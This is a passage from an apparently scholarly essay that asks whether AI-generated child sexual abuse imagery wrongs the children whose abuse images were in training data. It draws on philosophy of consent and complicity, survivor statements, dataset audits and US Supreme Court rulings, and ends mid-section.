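Hardly anyone disputes that the abuse wrongs the child, or that circulating the images wrongs the child again. The Phoenix 11, a group of survivors whose abusers recorded the abuse, say that anyone who accesses, possesses or shares the images violates their privacy. American courts also treat circulation as an injury separate from the abuse. It is less clear that training adds a wrong of its own. A sceptic could say that training on a photograph does nothing more to the child than storing it does.

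Amazon says it removed known abuse images from its data before training, so it stored them without using them. A child-protection body that trains a detection program on abuse images it already holds uses them without giving anyone a new copy. The difference between storing and using matters to the claim that generated imagery is victimless, because if only storing the images is wrong, a company can say that it did nothing wrong by training its model on them.

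### Consent, control and profit

The Phoenix 11 never agreed to anyone making the images, let alone training on them. Their statement to ministers from five countries, *Don't Leave CSAM Victims Behind in Legislative Efforts*, explains that services for taking down one's own pictures don't help them, because they never owned the imagery. *Large image datasets* (2020) argues generally that machine learning should treat consent as rigorously as medical research does, and criticises developers for relying on Creative Commons licences instead. Such a licence gives the copyright holder's permission, not that of the person in the picture.

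But abuse images are far from the only pictures used for training without consent. The Alannah & Madeline Foundation's *Misuse of children's images* argues that training on children's ordinary photographs without consent violates their right to protection from exploitation, even if nobody misuses the model. *Generative AI*, from a United Nations institute, lists children whose innocent pictures developers used for training among the technology's victims. If the lack of consent were the whole wrong, an abuse survivor would have the same complaint as a child photographed at a birthday party, and a picture of a lighthouse could have as many victims as an abuse image generated by the same model.

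In *The Wrongness of Rape* (2000), the legal philosophers Gardner and Shute similarly argue that a lack of consent cannot explain what is especially wrong with rape, because many other acts are wrong without consent, such as shaking someone's hand or stripping her wallpaper.

Control over an intimate record better explains what sets abuse images apart. The person in a birthday photograph may not care who has it, but a survivor has a strong interest in nobody having the record of her abuse, and every new holder sets that interest back. Developers who trained on LAION-5B each had to download the pictures, which added to the number of holders. Thiel told the Canadian Press, in paNOW's *Slap in the face* (2023), that people had already downloaded the data and would keep using it.

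Profit is a weaker ground for saying that training wrongs the child, at least if the amount matters. If a company earned $1 billion from a model and credited every entry in LAION-5B equally, each picture would account for about 17 cents. The Phoenix 11 object to platforms and storage services earning money from the offenders who use them. A survivor could likewise object to a developer earning anything from her picture, however small its share.

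People may be offended by the very use of an abuse image for training. Gardner and Shute hold that rape is wrong because it is the sheer use of a person, as if she were a thing. Training on a photograph does not use anyone's body, so the parallel is loose. But the photograph records a child whom someone treated as a thing, and the developer in turn treats that record as raw material.

An essay in the AI Incident Database compares image generators to Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on one child's misery. The comparison overstates how much the generators depended on abuse images, since the experiments suggest they did not need them. The developers may still have done wrong by using the images, and a survivor might find it worse that they used her picture for so little benefit.

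### What survivors have said about training

The Phoenix 11's statements on Apple's scanning plans and to the five countries are about the circulation of images, and neither mentions training. Much of the public reaction has come from organisations that work with survivors. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told the Canadian Press that the LAION-5B findings were "another slap in the face to victims". The Internet Watch Foundation's *The horror and the heartbreak* describes a survivor, whom it calls Olivia, whose images offenders have gathered to train models. Those models make new pictures of her, so the wrong of training on her images is hard to separate from the wrong of depicting her again.

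In August 2026 a survivor sued xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, as Jane Doe 1. According to YAC News' *Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok on real child rape media* (2026), NCMEC identified her in the early 2000s, and the FBI still writes to her when her images turn up in a new prosecution. Her lawyers allege that xAI's training data included images of her that have been on NCMEC's hash list for years, and that the Canadian centre has identified Grok-generated material that depicts her.

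She has not yet proved any of this. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images* reports that xAI did not respond to a request for comment. Part of her case rests on an inference from Grok's terms, which let xAI train on public X posts by default. Her lawyers infer that abuse images posted on X entered the training data. No outsider has published an audit of that data.

The lawsuit is the clearest example of a survivor objecting to training, but her lawyers claim a new injury "each time Grok created new CSAM concerning Plaintiff", which ties the injury to pictures that show her. A court could decide in her favour without deciding whether the training alone would have wronged her. The lawyers also complain, though, that xAI has never claimed to have removed the influence of such images from its model. According to AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated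 images* (2026), she wants the court to order the destruction of any illegal material the company holds.

### Nobody looks at the picture

The Phoenix 11 find it hard to describe what it is like to know that at any moment a stranger may be looking at their images and enjoying them. During training, only a program processes the images. If circulating them were wrong only because strangers look at them, training on them would not be wrong in the same way.

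But the Phoenix 11 object to possession as well as viewing. If a collector keeps an abuse photograph on a disk that he never opens, most people would say that the child is entitled to have him destroy it, partly because he or the disk's next owner might look. The same is true of a company that keeps the photograph in its training collection.

People also handle training pictures, for instance to label them. Creţu and colleagues thought it unethical to hire outsiders to label pictures of identifiable minors without the minors' consent, even though the pictures were harmless photographs of celebrities' children. They add that researchers should ideally ask the child and a parent for consent, which would probably mean collecting new pictures.

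If no one views the image, the gravest part of the wrong is absent, but the wrong of holding it remains. If the company deletes its copies after training, only the objection to using the image is left.

### The model keeps only statistical traces

A developer might reply that nothing of the child remains in the finished model, because its weights are far too small to store the pictures it was trained on.

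This is a good answer to the objection that the model is itself a record of the abuse, but it doesn't answer the objection that the developer had no right to use the picture. A doctor who experimented on a patient's tissue without permission could not defend himself by saying he had kept only the average of a thousand samples.

How long the wrong lasts does depend on how much of the image remains in the model. A company wrongs the child for as long as it keeps a copy on its disks. If the wrong lies in the act of training, it ended when training did, though the company may still owe the child something for it. But the wrong continues if the model memorised the image, because a model that can reproduce a photograph of a child's abuse still contains that photograph in a usable form.

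### The survivor may never find out

Many survivors will never learn whether a particular developer trained on their images. Philosophers use the case of an undetected voyeur to discuss whether people can be wronged without knowing it. Boonin (2017) gives the example of a Denver-area motel owner who reportedly spied on his guests for decades. The owner insisted that he did no harm because the guests did not know.

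Gardner and Shute use a harder case, a rape whose victim was unconscious and never learns of it. They define harm as a change for the worse in someone's life, and they construct the case so that nobody's life changes at all. They take it as obvious that the rape is still wrong, and they support this with an argument about victims who do find out:

1. Victims who know what happened to them are typically distressed, and their distress is reasonable.
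2. Distress is reasonable only if there was something to be distressed about.
3. So the act was wrong before the distress began, and the distress cannot be what made it wrong.

If the harm made the act wrong, they add, a victim's distress would be a mistake on her part.

*Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009) argues that secret watching is not wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicises it, and that several philosophers have failed to show otherwise. But it also argues that voyeurism can do grave harm once it comes to light and that the law should punish it severely to that extent. It concedes that the intuition against secret watching is hard to shake.

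A third position falls between these two. A contributor to the website AskPhilosophers distinguishes between frustrating what matters to a person and making her believe it has been frustrated. On that view, a voyeur can harm people who never find out, because their privacy mattered to them and they lost it. Solomon (2010), answering another question on the site, thinks an undiscovered voyeur probably harms his relationship with the person he watches, and may wrong her even if he hurts nobody.

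| View | Does undiscovered use harm her? | Does it wrong her? |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner and Shute | No, if it never changes her life | Yes |
| AskPhilosophers | Yes, if it frustrates something that matters to her | It can |
| *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* | No | No |

All three views were developed for acts against a person's body or privacy, so applying them to training takes a further step. On an adapted version of Gardner and Shute's argument, if survivors are reasonably distressed to learn that a developer trained on their images, there must be something wrong with the training. A sceptic can answer that their distress is reasonable because the images were online at all, and that learning of the training only reminded them of this. The argument therefore supports the claim that training wrongs survivors, but does not show that this wrong is separate from the wrong of circulating the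 images.

Even the view that training on an abuse image does not wrong the child gives developers little defense in practice. It applies only if the training stays secret, and Thiel's audit of LAION-5B was widely reported. Survivors may also suffer from uncertainty. Jane Doe 1 has received "countless notifications" that investigators found her images, but she still cannot know who else has them.

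### The developer did not know

A developer who unknowingly downloads an abuse image may be blameless and still have to give it up. In the same way, a man who takes the wrong coat from a restaurant by mistake is not to blame, but the owner is still entitled to have it back.

404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Mark Russo, who makes mobile apps, uploaded a widely used research dataset to his Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. Google suspended his accounts. He reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal. Few people would blame Russo, but the children in those images still had a claim that he not keep them.

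Ignorance also limits what a developer can be responsible for. *Wrongful Observation* (2019) lists grounds that philosophers have proposed for making someone bear the burden of preventing or correcting another person's wrong: causally contributing to it, sharing certain intentions with the wrongdoer, or belonging to certain groups with him. A developer who unknowingly trained on an old photograph neither contributed to the abuse in it nor shared the abuser's intentions, so any wrong he did the child has to come from his own copying and use of the photograph.

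The excuse weakens if the developer could easily have found out. Richardson calls the presence of known abuse images in such datasets "largely preventable", and Thiel argues that the compilers should have screened the data before releasing it. A company that trained on an unscreened web collection in 2021 had some excuse, but one that did so after the audit of December 2023 was taking a known risk with other people's images.

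### Hash lists and classifiers

Tools that protect children are the hardest cases for the claim that training on an abuse image wrongs the child in it, because people build these tools from the same images. To make a hash list, a program reads an abuse image in full while nobody watches, much as a training program does. The Phoenix 11 welcome this. When Apple planned to check images that users uploaded to its servers against known abuse material, they said that scanning tools gave them "profound hope". They criticised Apple only for not doing enough, since its system would raise no alert until an account held 30 matches.

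These survivors therefore don't object simply to a program processing the picture. Control most likely explains the difference, since a hash list helps get a survivor's images taken down, and companies that use it receive fingerprints instead of pictures. Individual consent doesn't explain it, because a few survivors cannot consent for everyone else whose images are on the lists.

CSAM classifiers are a closer parallel to image generators, because developers adjust a classifier's weights using the images themselves. If training on an abuse image always wrongs the child, training a classifier does too. A supporter of the training-data argument could accept this and say that protecting other children justifies the wrong, or could say that a protective purpose and strict control of the images mean there is no wrong. Under both answers, training classifiers is permissible and careless commercial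 training is not, but under the first, the classifier's developer still owes the children shown something, such as an effort to use as few images as possible.

Training a classifier on an abuse image mostly benefits other children, whereas adding the image to a hash list benefits the child in it. The Phoenix 11 want to spare future children what they went through, but they were writing about scanning for known images, and survivors might judge classifier training differently. They also expect to be asked, and in *We Are Those Children* they complained that scientists who criticised the European Union's proposed rules on abuse material had apparently not consulted any survivors.

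Researchers have looked for ways to train detectors without abuse images. According to *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), only authorised bodies can obtain abuse images to train on, and adult pornography gives a detector only part of the training it needs. In *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020), Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues trained classifiers on metadata, which is information about a file rather than its contents. They point out that metadata is not a record of a crime. Using the images becomes harder to justify as these substitutes improve.

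Monash University and the Australian Federal Police have tried to build protective tools using photographs given with consent. In Monash's *Crowdsourcing to combat child abuse*, researchers ask adults for photographs of themselves as children, which will teach a program to recognise children in safe situations and so help it identify unsafe ones. The police told the Port Stephens Examiner that they did not want to take pictures from the internet because the children in them had not consented.

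According to the Australian Federal Police's *AFP launches call to action to help combat child sexual abuse*, contributors can withdraw their photographs from the dataset, though that would not undo any training already done with them. The project supplies only ordinary pictures, so it cannot replace examples of abuse. In principle, adult survivors could consent to the use of their own images, but many victims remain unidentified, and some images show several children.

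### NudeNet and the limits of a good purpose

Researchers used the NudeNet image collection to build nudity detectors that help people moderate content and sometimes protect children. That purpose is far better than an offender's, but anyone could download the collection, including its abuse images, until the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had those images removed.

| Use of abuse images | Who holds the images | Who mainly benefits |
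|---|---|---|
| Hash list | Authorised bodies | The children shown, and others |
| CSAM classifier | Authorised bodies | Other children |
| NudeNet | Anyone who downloaded it | Researchers and moderators |
| Generator trained on unscreened web data | Each developer | The company and its users |

NudeNet shows that a good purpose does not make up for careless handling. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection wants dataset distributors and users to check for abuse images, with help from bodies that can lawfully verify them, and research ethics boards to ask where a project's data came from. It does not ask researchers to stop building detectors like NudeNet. Safeguards alone would not be enough for a commercial image generator. A company that knowingly trained one on abuse images, even if it stored them securely, would have no protective purpose to weigh against the children's claim that it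 leave their images alone.

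## Whether the generated image shares in that wrong

Even if a developer wrongs a child by training on a photograph of her abuse, the training-data argument needs its last premise, transfer, which is that a wholly synthetic image produced later shares in that wrong. Since a picture cannot wrong anyone by itself, the premise has to mean that people who make, sell or keep the generated image wrong the child in the training photograph, or share responsibility for what the developer did to her.

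A generated image might share in the wrong done in training in three ways. The abuse photographs may have helped to cause the image, the people who make or sell it may benefit from an injustice, or they may become complicit by joining in the wrong or endorsing it.

### Causal contribution and many small effects

The simplest argument that the generated image shares in the wrong is that the abuse photographs helped to cause it. But not everything that a wrong causes shares in it. Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, imagine a terrorist bomb that badly injures several people. Bill escapes to a café, where he meets Susan, and they build a very profitable business together. The bombing caused their partnership, but the partnership does not wrong the injured.

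Another difficulty is that people are responsible for the effects of what they do, and someone who requests an image today has no effect on a training run that ended years ago. Those who think the image shares in the wrong can reply that each generated image is a new use of the photographs the model learned from. The user would then be doing something to the children now, but it would still be unclear whether so slight a use can matter.

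The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that very small effects can matter. His rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) describes many wounded, thirsty men in a desert and as many helpers, each with a pint of water. The helpers can pour their pints into a cart, and the men will share the water equally. Each pint gives each man only a drop, perhaps too little to notice, but every helper still ought to pour. The same reasoning applies to harm. If thousands of drivers in a smoggy city fail to repair their exhausts, each acts wrongly, although no single car makes a noticeable difference.

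A developer can't dismiss the abuse photographs just because they were a tiny share of its training data. If every picture in LAION-5B contributed equally to everything a model draws, the 1,008 confirmed abuse entries would account for about one part in 5.8 million of each output. Over 100 million outputs, that would add up to the equivalent of about 17 pictures.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that all contributions are equal. Parfit notes that an extra contribution may add less than the average one, or nothing, as when someone pours another pint into a water cart that is already full. Similarly, if a model can already produce abuse imagery by combining what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and pictures of adults, the abuse photographs add little or nothing to that ability. The experiments with harmless subjects suggest that large general models are close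 to this point, though nobody has measured how close.

### When removing the abuse images changes nothing

In Parfit's example of overdetermination, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each man can truthfully say that his shot made no difference. Parfit had answered in an earlier book that the men act wrongly because together they harm him.

That group-based answer works for abuse photographs that could each stand in for the others, like the three photographs of the lighthouse, which made a difference together though no single one did. It fails if the model could have produced the same kind of picture without any of them. The two gunmen differ from that case because their victim would have lived if neither had fired. To stop a general model from producing such pictures, a developer would probably have to remove a great many ordinary pictures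 from its training data as well. The group that together made the difference would then include a photograph of a child at a birthday party, and the abused children would have no special claim to be the image's victims.

By 1988 Parfit had rejected his group-based answer as a mistake. He now held that, in the sense that matters morally, harming someone requires leaving them worse off, so neither gunman harms the victim. Each acts wrongly because of what he believed or intended. If neither knew about the other, each did wrong by trying to kill. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because this made it likely that the other would shoot. *Overdetermination and Obligation*, a later chapter that argues against Parfit's group-based view, also makes intentions decisive in such cases.

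On this approach, a developer who carelessly downloads abuse photographs among billions of other pictures differs from someone who selects them for training, even if both models could produce the same image. But the difference lies in the trainers' intentions, which a stranger doesn't acquire by later using the model.

A supporter might appeal to output dependence and say that this exact picture would not exist without the abuse photographs. In *Causeless complicity* (2007), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz shows why such differences prove little. Someone who gives a murderer a red shirt instead of a green one changes a detail of the murder but contributes nothing to the killing. Altering a few pixels makes the same kind of difference.

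### Benefiting from an injustice

People who had no part in a wrong may still owe something to its victim if they gained from it. In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt imagines four people who farm separate parts of an island and each need 200 kilos of their crop a year to live. One of them, D, secretly tries to divert an underground river towards her own land but bungles it. Her crop and C's fail, B's doubles to 400 kilos, and D kills herself. A, who works from dawn to dusk and always grows 700 kilos, could most easily spare the 200 that C needs. Butt thinks B still has a special reason to help, because her surplus came from the same act that ruined C.

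Barry and Wiens think a beneficiary owes the victim something only if keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. If a thief gives Susan a car he stole from John, she sustains John's loss as long as she keeps it. If she sells the car, John's claim moves to the money, a step lawyers call tracing. Her café partnership with Bill, by contrast, does not sustain anyone's injuries.

Abuse photographs on a company's disks are like the stolen car, because each survivor has a claim that the company not keep photographs of her. A generated image is much less like it. Tracing a survivor's claim into the image would require showing that the image stands in for her photograph, and no data attribution method can reliably show that for a large general model. It is also doubtful that the company gained anything from the abuse photographs, since the model might have worked just as well without them.

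The company may also have gained by saving the cost of screening its data. Barry and Wiens allow for benefits from an unjust practice instead of a particular stolen thing. Their example is a law firm that makes it harder for women to win promotion. No woman can claim any particular man's post, but the men who benefit still owe the women something. Companies that trained on unscreened collections arguably benefited from a practice that ignored survivors' claims. However, that benefit applies equally to every picture the model generates, including pictures of apples, so it can't explain why abuse imagery in particular would have victims.

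These theories are also about duties to put things right. Susan has to return the car, but her trips in it were not further thefts. Similarly, a company could owe survivors something for its gains even if each generated image does not wrong them again. Philosophers disagree about whom a beneficiary should repay. *The Moral Taintedness of Benefiting from Injustice* argues that the victim need not have suffered the particular injustice behind the benefit, though the cause and degree of her suffering matter. This view would suit cases in which nobody can identify the children in the data.

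The case is stronger against people who seek out the benefit. An essay from the Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that benefiting from an injustice can be wrong, especially if it is deliberate, although some people may keep what they gained. Someone who prefers a model because it learned from real abuse is benefiting deliberately.

### Complicity without making a difference

Kutz's theory of complicity avoids the problem of overdetermination because it doesn't require anyone to have made a difference. Under his Complicity Principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, people are accountable for a wrong if they intentionally take part in it. They need only a participatory intention, which is an intention to do their part in something a group does together. When one person buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic, each has such an intention.

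Kutz's central example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an airman whose own bombs did not change the number of deaths still has a permanent moral connection to those deaths, which somebody at home in Iowa lacks. He should respond with regret and self-scrutiny, for example. Taking part does not make everyone equally blameworthy. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) treats participation as a threshold for being accountable in some form, and argues that the right response depends on how the participant, the victim and any onlookers are related.

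Under this theory, the connection between a generated image and the wrong of training on abuse photographs depends on what people know and intend. Someone who types a request into a general model doesn't intend to take part in its training and may have no idea what the data contained. That person may be doing something seriously wrong, but is not complicit in the training.

The order of events matters too. Kutz discusses Larkin, a New Zealander who overheard men planning to rob a liquor store and decided, without telling them, to keep watch outside. Kutz thinks a secret lookout can be an accomplice even if his help makes no difference. But Larkin said he had arrived after the burglary was over, and the appeal court agreed that nobody can assist in a completed act. It convicted him as an accessory after the fact instead. A person who uses a finished model is in a similar position in relation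 to its training.

Kutz allows that, in limited cases, people can become responsible for a wrong by approving of it afterwards. His example is American government lawyers whose memoranda defended abusive interrogations, some of which may already have happened. A user who learns that a model was trained on abuse photographs and welcomes the fact might be responsible in this way, but a user who never learns of it could not be.

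Employees are harder to excuse because they keep working after they find out. Kutz describes an engineer who designs control modules for a company and has reason to believe that it also puts them in land mines. Pauer-Studer reports that Kutz holds the engineer complicit through his constant dealings with the company, even if he dislikes its aims. She objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, because people can deceive themselves into feeling detached. She asks instead whether their account of their job is coherent, given what the organisation does. Under either theory, an employee who knows about the abuse photographs and keeps selling the model could be complicit.

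### The Pernkopf atlas and the Dachau data

Doctors have long disagreed about whether to use the products of Nazi crimes. Eduard Pernkopf, a Nazi anatomist in Vienna, produced an atlas so detailed that some surgeons still consult it. His institute received the bodies of more than 1,300 people executed by the regime, and some of the drawings probably show them. At Dachau, doctors killed prisoners in experiments on extreme cold, and later researchers disagreed about using the results to treat hypothermia. The surgeon Robert Berger argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1990 that the data were too unreliable to use anyway.

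Those who permit use of the atlas usually point to the patients it helps. Rabbi Joseph Polak's 2017 opinion, part of the recommendations known as the Vienna Protocol, allows surgeons to consult it as long as they disclose its origins. Nothing similar could justify generated abuse imagery, because it treats no patient.

The Dachau measurements also depended completely on the crimes, whereas a general image generator would probably be much the same without the abuse photographs in its training data. The Pernkopf drawings are more comparable to a generated image of a real child, since a drawing of an executed prisoner also depicts a victim.

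The comparison with the atlas fails most clearly on whether the wrong passes from the source to what it helps produce. Critics of the atlas say that surgeons should not use it, but not that a nerve repaired with its help shares in the executions. The atlas corresponds to the training photographs, and the repaired nerve to the generated image. Anyone who rejects the atlas therefore has a reason to accept that training on abuse photographs wrongs the children in them, but not yet a reason to think that every output does. The abuse photographs are worse than the atlas in one respect, because many of the children are alive and people are still passing their images around.

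### Four cases

The three routes lead to different results for different models and images.

| Case | Causal contribution | Benefit | Complicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model with a handful of abuse images among billions | Probably slight | Mainly the saved cost of screening | People who knew and carried on |
| Model with no abuse images | None | None | None |
| Model further trained on abuse images | Substantial | Clear for people who sell or seek out its output | The trainer, and users who know |
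| Output that shows a real child | The child is a victim whatever the training data | Same | Same |

The premise that the wrong done in training carries over to the generated image is weak for a general model whose training data included a handful of abuse images. The developer may have wronged the children in those images and may owe them something for it, but generating a wholly synthetic image makes at most very slight further use of their photographs.

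If a model truly had no abuse images in its training data, there is no wrong of that kind to transfer.

The wrong most plausibly carries over to the generated image when someone has further trained the model on abuse images. Those images are no longer a tiny share of the data, the trainer chose them for what they show, and people who knowingly use or sell the model take part in a continuing practice. If users' interest encourages the trainer to add more photographs, their requests also contribute to later wrongs, which avoids the problem of timing. A user who doesn't know about the further training is less to blame, but the children in the training images still have a strong complaint about what the model produces.

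An image that shows a real child has a victim whatever the model learned from, but the children in the training data may have separate claims. If someone trains a model on images of one child and uses it to depict another, the second child is a victim because the picture shows her. The first child's claim depends on the premise that the wrong done to her carries over to the generated image.

### What a clean model would change

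The strongest objection to relying on the training-data argument concerns the second case:

1. Suppose that wholly synthetic CSAM has victims only because the model learned from abuse images.
2. A model that never trained on abuse images may still be able to produce such pictures.
3. Pictures from that model would then have no victims.

A defender of the victimless claim could accept the whole training-data argument and ask for a model trained without abuse images. Such a model is likely, because image models can combine concepts they learned separately. In the experiment with celebrity faces, two models trained on entirely different photographs drew nearly the same face. If the same happened with abuse imagery, only one of two nearly identical pictures would have victims.

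A supporter can reply that history often matters in this way. If one of two identical cars is stolen, its owner has a claim to that car and not to the other. But most people who object to abuse imagery would object to both pictures, and the history of one cannot explain their objection to the other.

The better reply is that the training data were never the only reason to object to these images. Ó Ciardha and colleagues count CSAM in training data as a harm, but list the harms of the outputs separately. They also leave open whether some carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI-generated CSAM, could help certain people avoid offending. Such material would have to be legal, and it could not depict real children or be built from representations of them. That last condition is much stricter than removing abuse images from the training data, since it would also exclude a model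 trained on ordinary family photographs.

### Harms that need no abuse images in training

Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe seven kinds of harm from AI-generated CSAM. Some, such as those from fake nude images that teenagers make of their classmates, involve real children, so the claim that the imagery is victimless does not apply to them. Wholly synthetic images can also cause the others, though the evidence for them is uneven. The paper is a review, with no new survey or experiment. One author formerly led child safety at Google, and another works for Thorn, which provides services to technology companies.

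The evidence is most direct for grooming. Child-protection organisations report that offenders use fully synthetic images, as well as altered ones, to wear down children's resistance. The Critic describes a Wisconsin man whom American prosecutors charged in 2024 with producing AI-generated abuse images and sending some to a minor. Such cases refute the claim that wholly synthetic images never harm a real child, but how often they happen is unknown. The best figure in the review is that 11 per cent of financial sexual extortion reports with identifiable tactics involved fabricated sexual images, but these were images of the child being blackmailed.

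Grooming also requires the offender to show the image to a child. If the maker keeps the image private, any harm has to come through its effect on him.

One such effect is normalisation, the worry that viewing these images makes abuse seem more acceptable. Studies of people who view CSAM suggest that they tend to play down the harm rather than openly endorse abuse, and saying "no child was involved" is an easy way to do that. A British survey in 2024 found that 40 per cent of adults either thought AI-generated CSAM was legal or were unsure. However, Ó Ciardha and colleagues concede that there is little evidence of a direct link between beliefs that minimise harm and the risk of offending.

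The central dispute is whether viewing the images leads people to abuse children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an anonymous dark-web survey of CSAM users that Insoll and colleagues published in 2022. Users who viewed such material more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to have sought contact with children, and many feared that their own behaviour would escalate. But people already inclined to approach children may also view more, so the survey can't show which came first. It also predates the spread of AI image generators.

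Some population studies suggest the opposite. One Czech study found fewer sexual offences after pornography, including CSAM, became easier to obtain. Ó Ciardha and colleagues doubt that natural experiments like this can isolate the cause, because much else may change in a country at the same time.

Malcolm (2025), who opposes broad bans, writes in *Drawing the line* that no empirical evidence supports the claim that fictional sexual content encourages abuse, and that emerging research finds no association with the risk of offending. He belongs to the Center for Online Safety and Liberty, which collected this research in its own report. His category of fictional material includes drawings and novels, so this finding may not hold for images that look like photographs.

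Later reporting has not settled whether viewing this imagery changes what people do offline. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) announced a new report based on what its analysts see. They can document what offenders make and share, including a growing number of realistic videos, but they can't observe how it affects viewers' behavior offline.

Investigators lose time even if the images have no effect on viewers. Police who find a realistic picture have to work out whether it shows a real child who needs help, which delays help for other children. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) quotes researchers who heard from NCMEC staff that some platforms report AI-generated files without labeling them. Platforms have reason to be cautious, because if they wrongly label a photograph as synthetic, police may set aside a child in danger. Pfefferkorn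 said on a Lawfare podcast that platforms face liability for guessing wrong and so have no incentive to put much effort into deciding, which leaves the work to others and could divert resources from real abuse cases. Ó Ciardha and colleagues do not estimate how many hours are lost.

### The substitution hypothesis

Some people accept that synthetic images do harm but hope that they prevent worse harm. Ó Ciardha and colleagues trace the academic version of this argument to the philosophers Moen and Sterri, who explored in 2018 whether computer-generated material might give some people an outlet that keeps them from abusing children.

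In The Critic, Sheepshanks offers evidence against the idea that generated images act as a substitute. Nobody in the online communities she studied described them that way. Users treated them as an addition to real abuse images, and some offered to trade real ones. This is good evidence that generated images don't replace real ones for those users, but her sample would not include people who used such images privately and never offended. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that members of some other forums, including ones for people with a sexual interest in children, do defend the substitution hypothesis and argue about it.

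They also reject the comparison with supervised drug treatment. A clinic gives measured doses and monitors the patient, whereas people use image generators in private and without limit. Users can also make the material steadily more extreme, which may contribute to escalation. These are reasons to doubt that unsupervised access would work as a treatment, though no trial has tested it.

Both sides may be right, because access to synthetic images could stop some people from abusing children and lead others to do it. The total effect would then depend on numbers that nobody has. Suppose 1,000 people gain access, 20 of them would otherwise have abused a child, and access stops ten of those 20. If access also leads just over 1 per cent of the other 980 to abuse a child, it creates about ten new offenders, and the total number of offenders stays about the same. Evidence that some people use the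 images instead of abusing a child would therefore not be enough to show that wider access protects children.

### Whether fictional material diverts police from real abuse

Malcolm uses the argument about investigators' time against the bans, arguing that police and prosecutors who pursue fictional material have less time for real abuse. According to his organisation's report, British prosecutions for images of real abuse have fallen by nearly 60 per cent since their peak in 2016–17. Prosecutions over fictional content have risen by about a third and now make up roughly 40 per cent of all image offences.

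These percentages don't show that one trend caused the other, and the two changes don't match well in size. For every 100 real-image prosecutions at the peak, there would now be about 40. If fictional cases make up 40 per cent of the present total, there would be about 27 of them, up from 20. That is a loss of about 60 real-image prosecutions and a gain of only seven fictional ones. The added fictional cases could account for the whole fall only if each took as much work as about nine real-image cases.

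Malcolm's figures may also have little bearing on realistic AI images. British law treats cartoons, drawings and other non-photographic pictures as a separate category of "prohibited" images. The IWF placed only 82 of the AI-generated items it assessed in 2025 in that category, about 1 per cent of the illegal total. The rest of the illegal items fell under the laws covering indecent photographs. If Malcolm's fictional category follows the same legal line, most realistic AI images would fall outside it.

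His argument is stronger for drawings and novels. He describes a 17-year-old girl in Costa Rica whom police arrested over artwork on her blog. Police who spend time on such cases are not protecting anyone from abuse. Legalising realistic synthetic images would not save the same effort, because an officer can see at a glance that a cartoon shows no real child but would still have to check whether a realistic image shows one.

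## How courts and legislatures decide whether there is a victim

A legislature can punish people for a picture without deciding that the picture has a victim. American courts have still had to consider whether there is one, because the First Amendment protects most pictures from government bans. Governments may ban obscene material for offending the community's standards, whether or not it harmed anyone, but they may ban sexual pictures of children that are not obscene only because making and circulating them harms real children.

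Under a test the Supreme Court set in 1973, a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

### A record that harms the child again

Paul Ferber, who ran a Manhattan bookshop, sold two films of young boys to an undercover police officer. A jury acquitted him of promoting an obscene performance but convicted him under a New York law that did not require proof of obscenity. The state's highest court held that this law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court disagreed in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), reasoning that whether a film appeals to the average person's sexual interest has no bearing on whether a child was harmed in making it.

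The justices found that distributing such films was "intrinsically related" to the abuse of children in two ways. First, a film permanently records the abuse, and circulating it adds to the harm. The justices quoted a legal scholar who wrote that a child must go through life knowing the recording is in circulation. Second, distribution pays for more abuse. Abusers make the films in secret but need a visible network to sell them, so punishing sellers may be the only practical way to eliminate the market.

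Police found four photographs of children at Clarence Osborne's home in Ohio, though he had not sold any. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court had held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court distinguished the two cases because Georgia had wanted to protect the viewer's mind, while Ohio wanted to protect the children in the pictures. According to Justia's summary, the Court also thought that a ban on possession would encourage owners to destroy the photographs.

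The Supreme Court's opinion in Osborne v. Ohio, which FindLaw reprints, says that the continued existence of the record harms the children by haunting them for years. This is the closest American authority for the view that a company wrongs a survivor by keeping her picture in a training collection that nobody looks at. Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site notes that the Court nevertheless reversed Osborne's conviction and sent the case back, because the trial judge had not told the jury that it had to find the photographs lewd.

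Both decisions assume that the picture shows the child whom the law is protecting. The concern about the market doesn't strictly need that assumption, because it would also apply to a product that shows no real child if that product gave people a reason to abuse children.

### Virtual images and the 2002 ruling

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any picture that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, including pictures made without any child. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the law in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that each film in *Ferber* had "a proximate link to the crime from which it came", while virtual images had no such link. The Court also pointed out that *Ferber* had suggested using an older performer who looked young, or simulating the scene, as lawful alternatives. A ban on virtual images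 would have removed an alternative that helped to justify the earlier ruling.

The majority treated morphed images, which are innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual, as a separate category. Kennedy wrote that they "implicate the interests of real children". Nobody had challenged the ban on them, so the Court left it in force. Federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions for such images. American law therefore already treats a child whose likeness is used in a sexual image as a victim, even if the child was not sexually abused to make it.

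The government offered four other reasons for the ban, and the Court rejected each:

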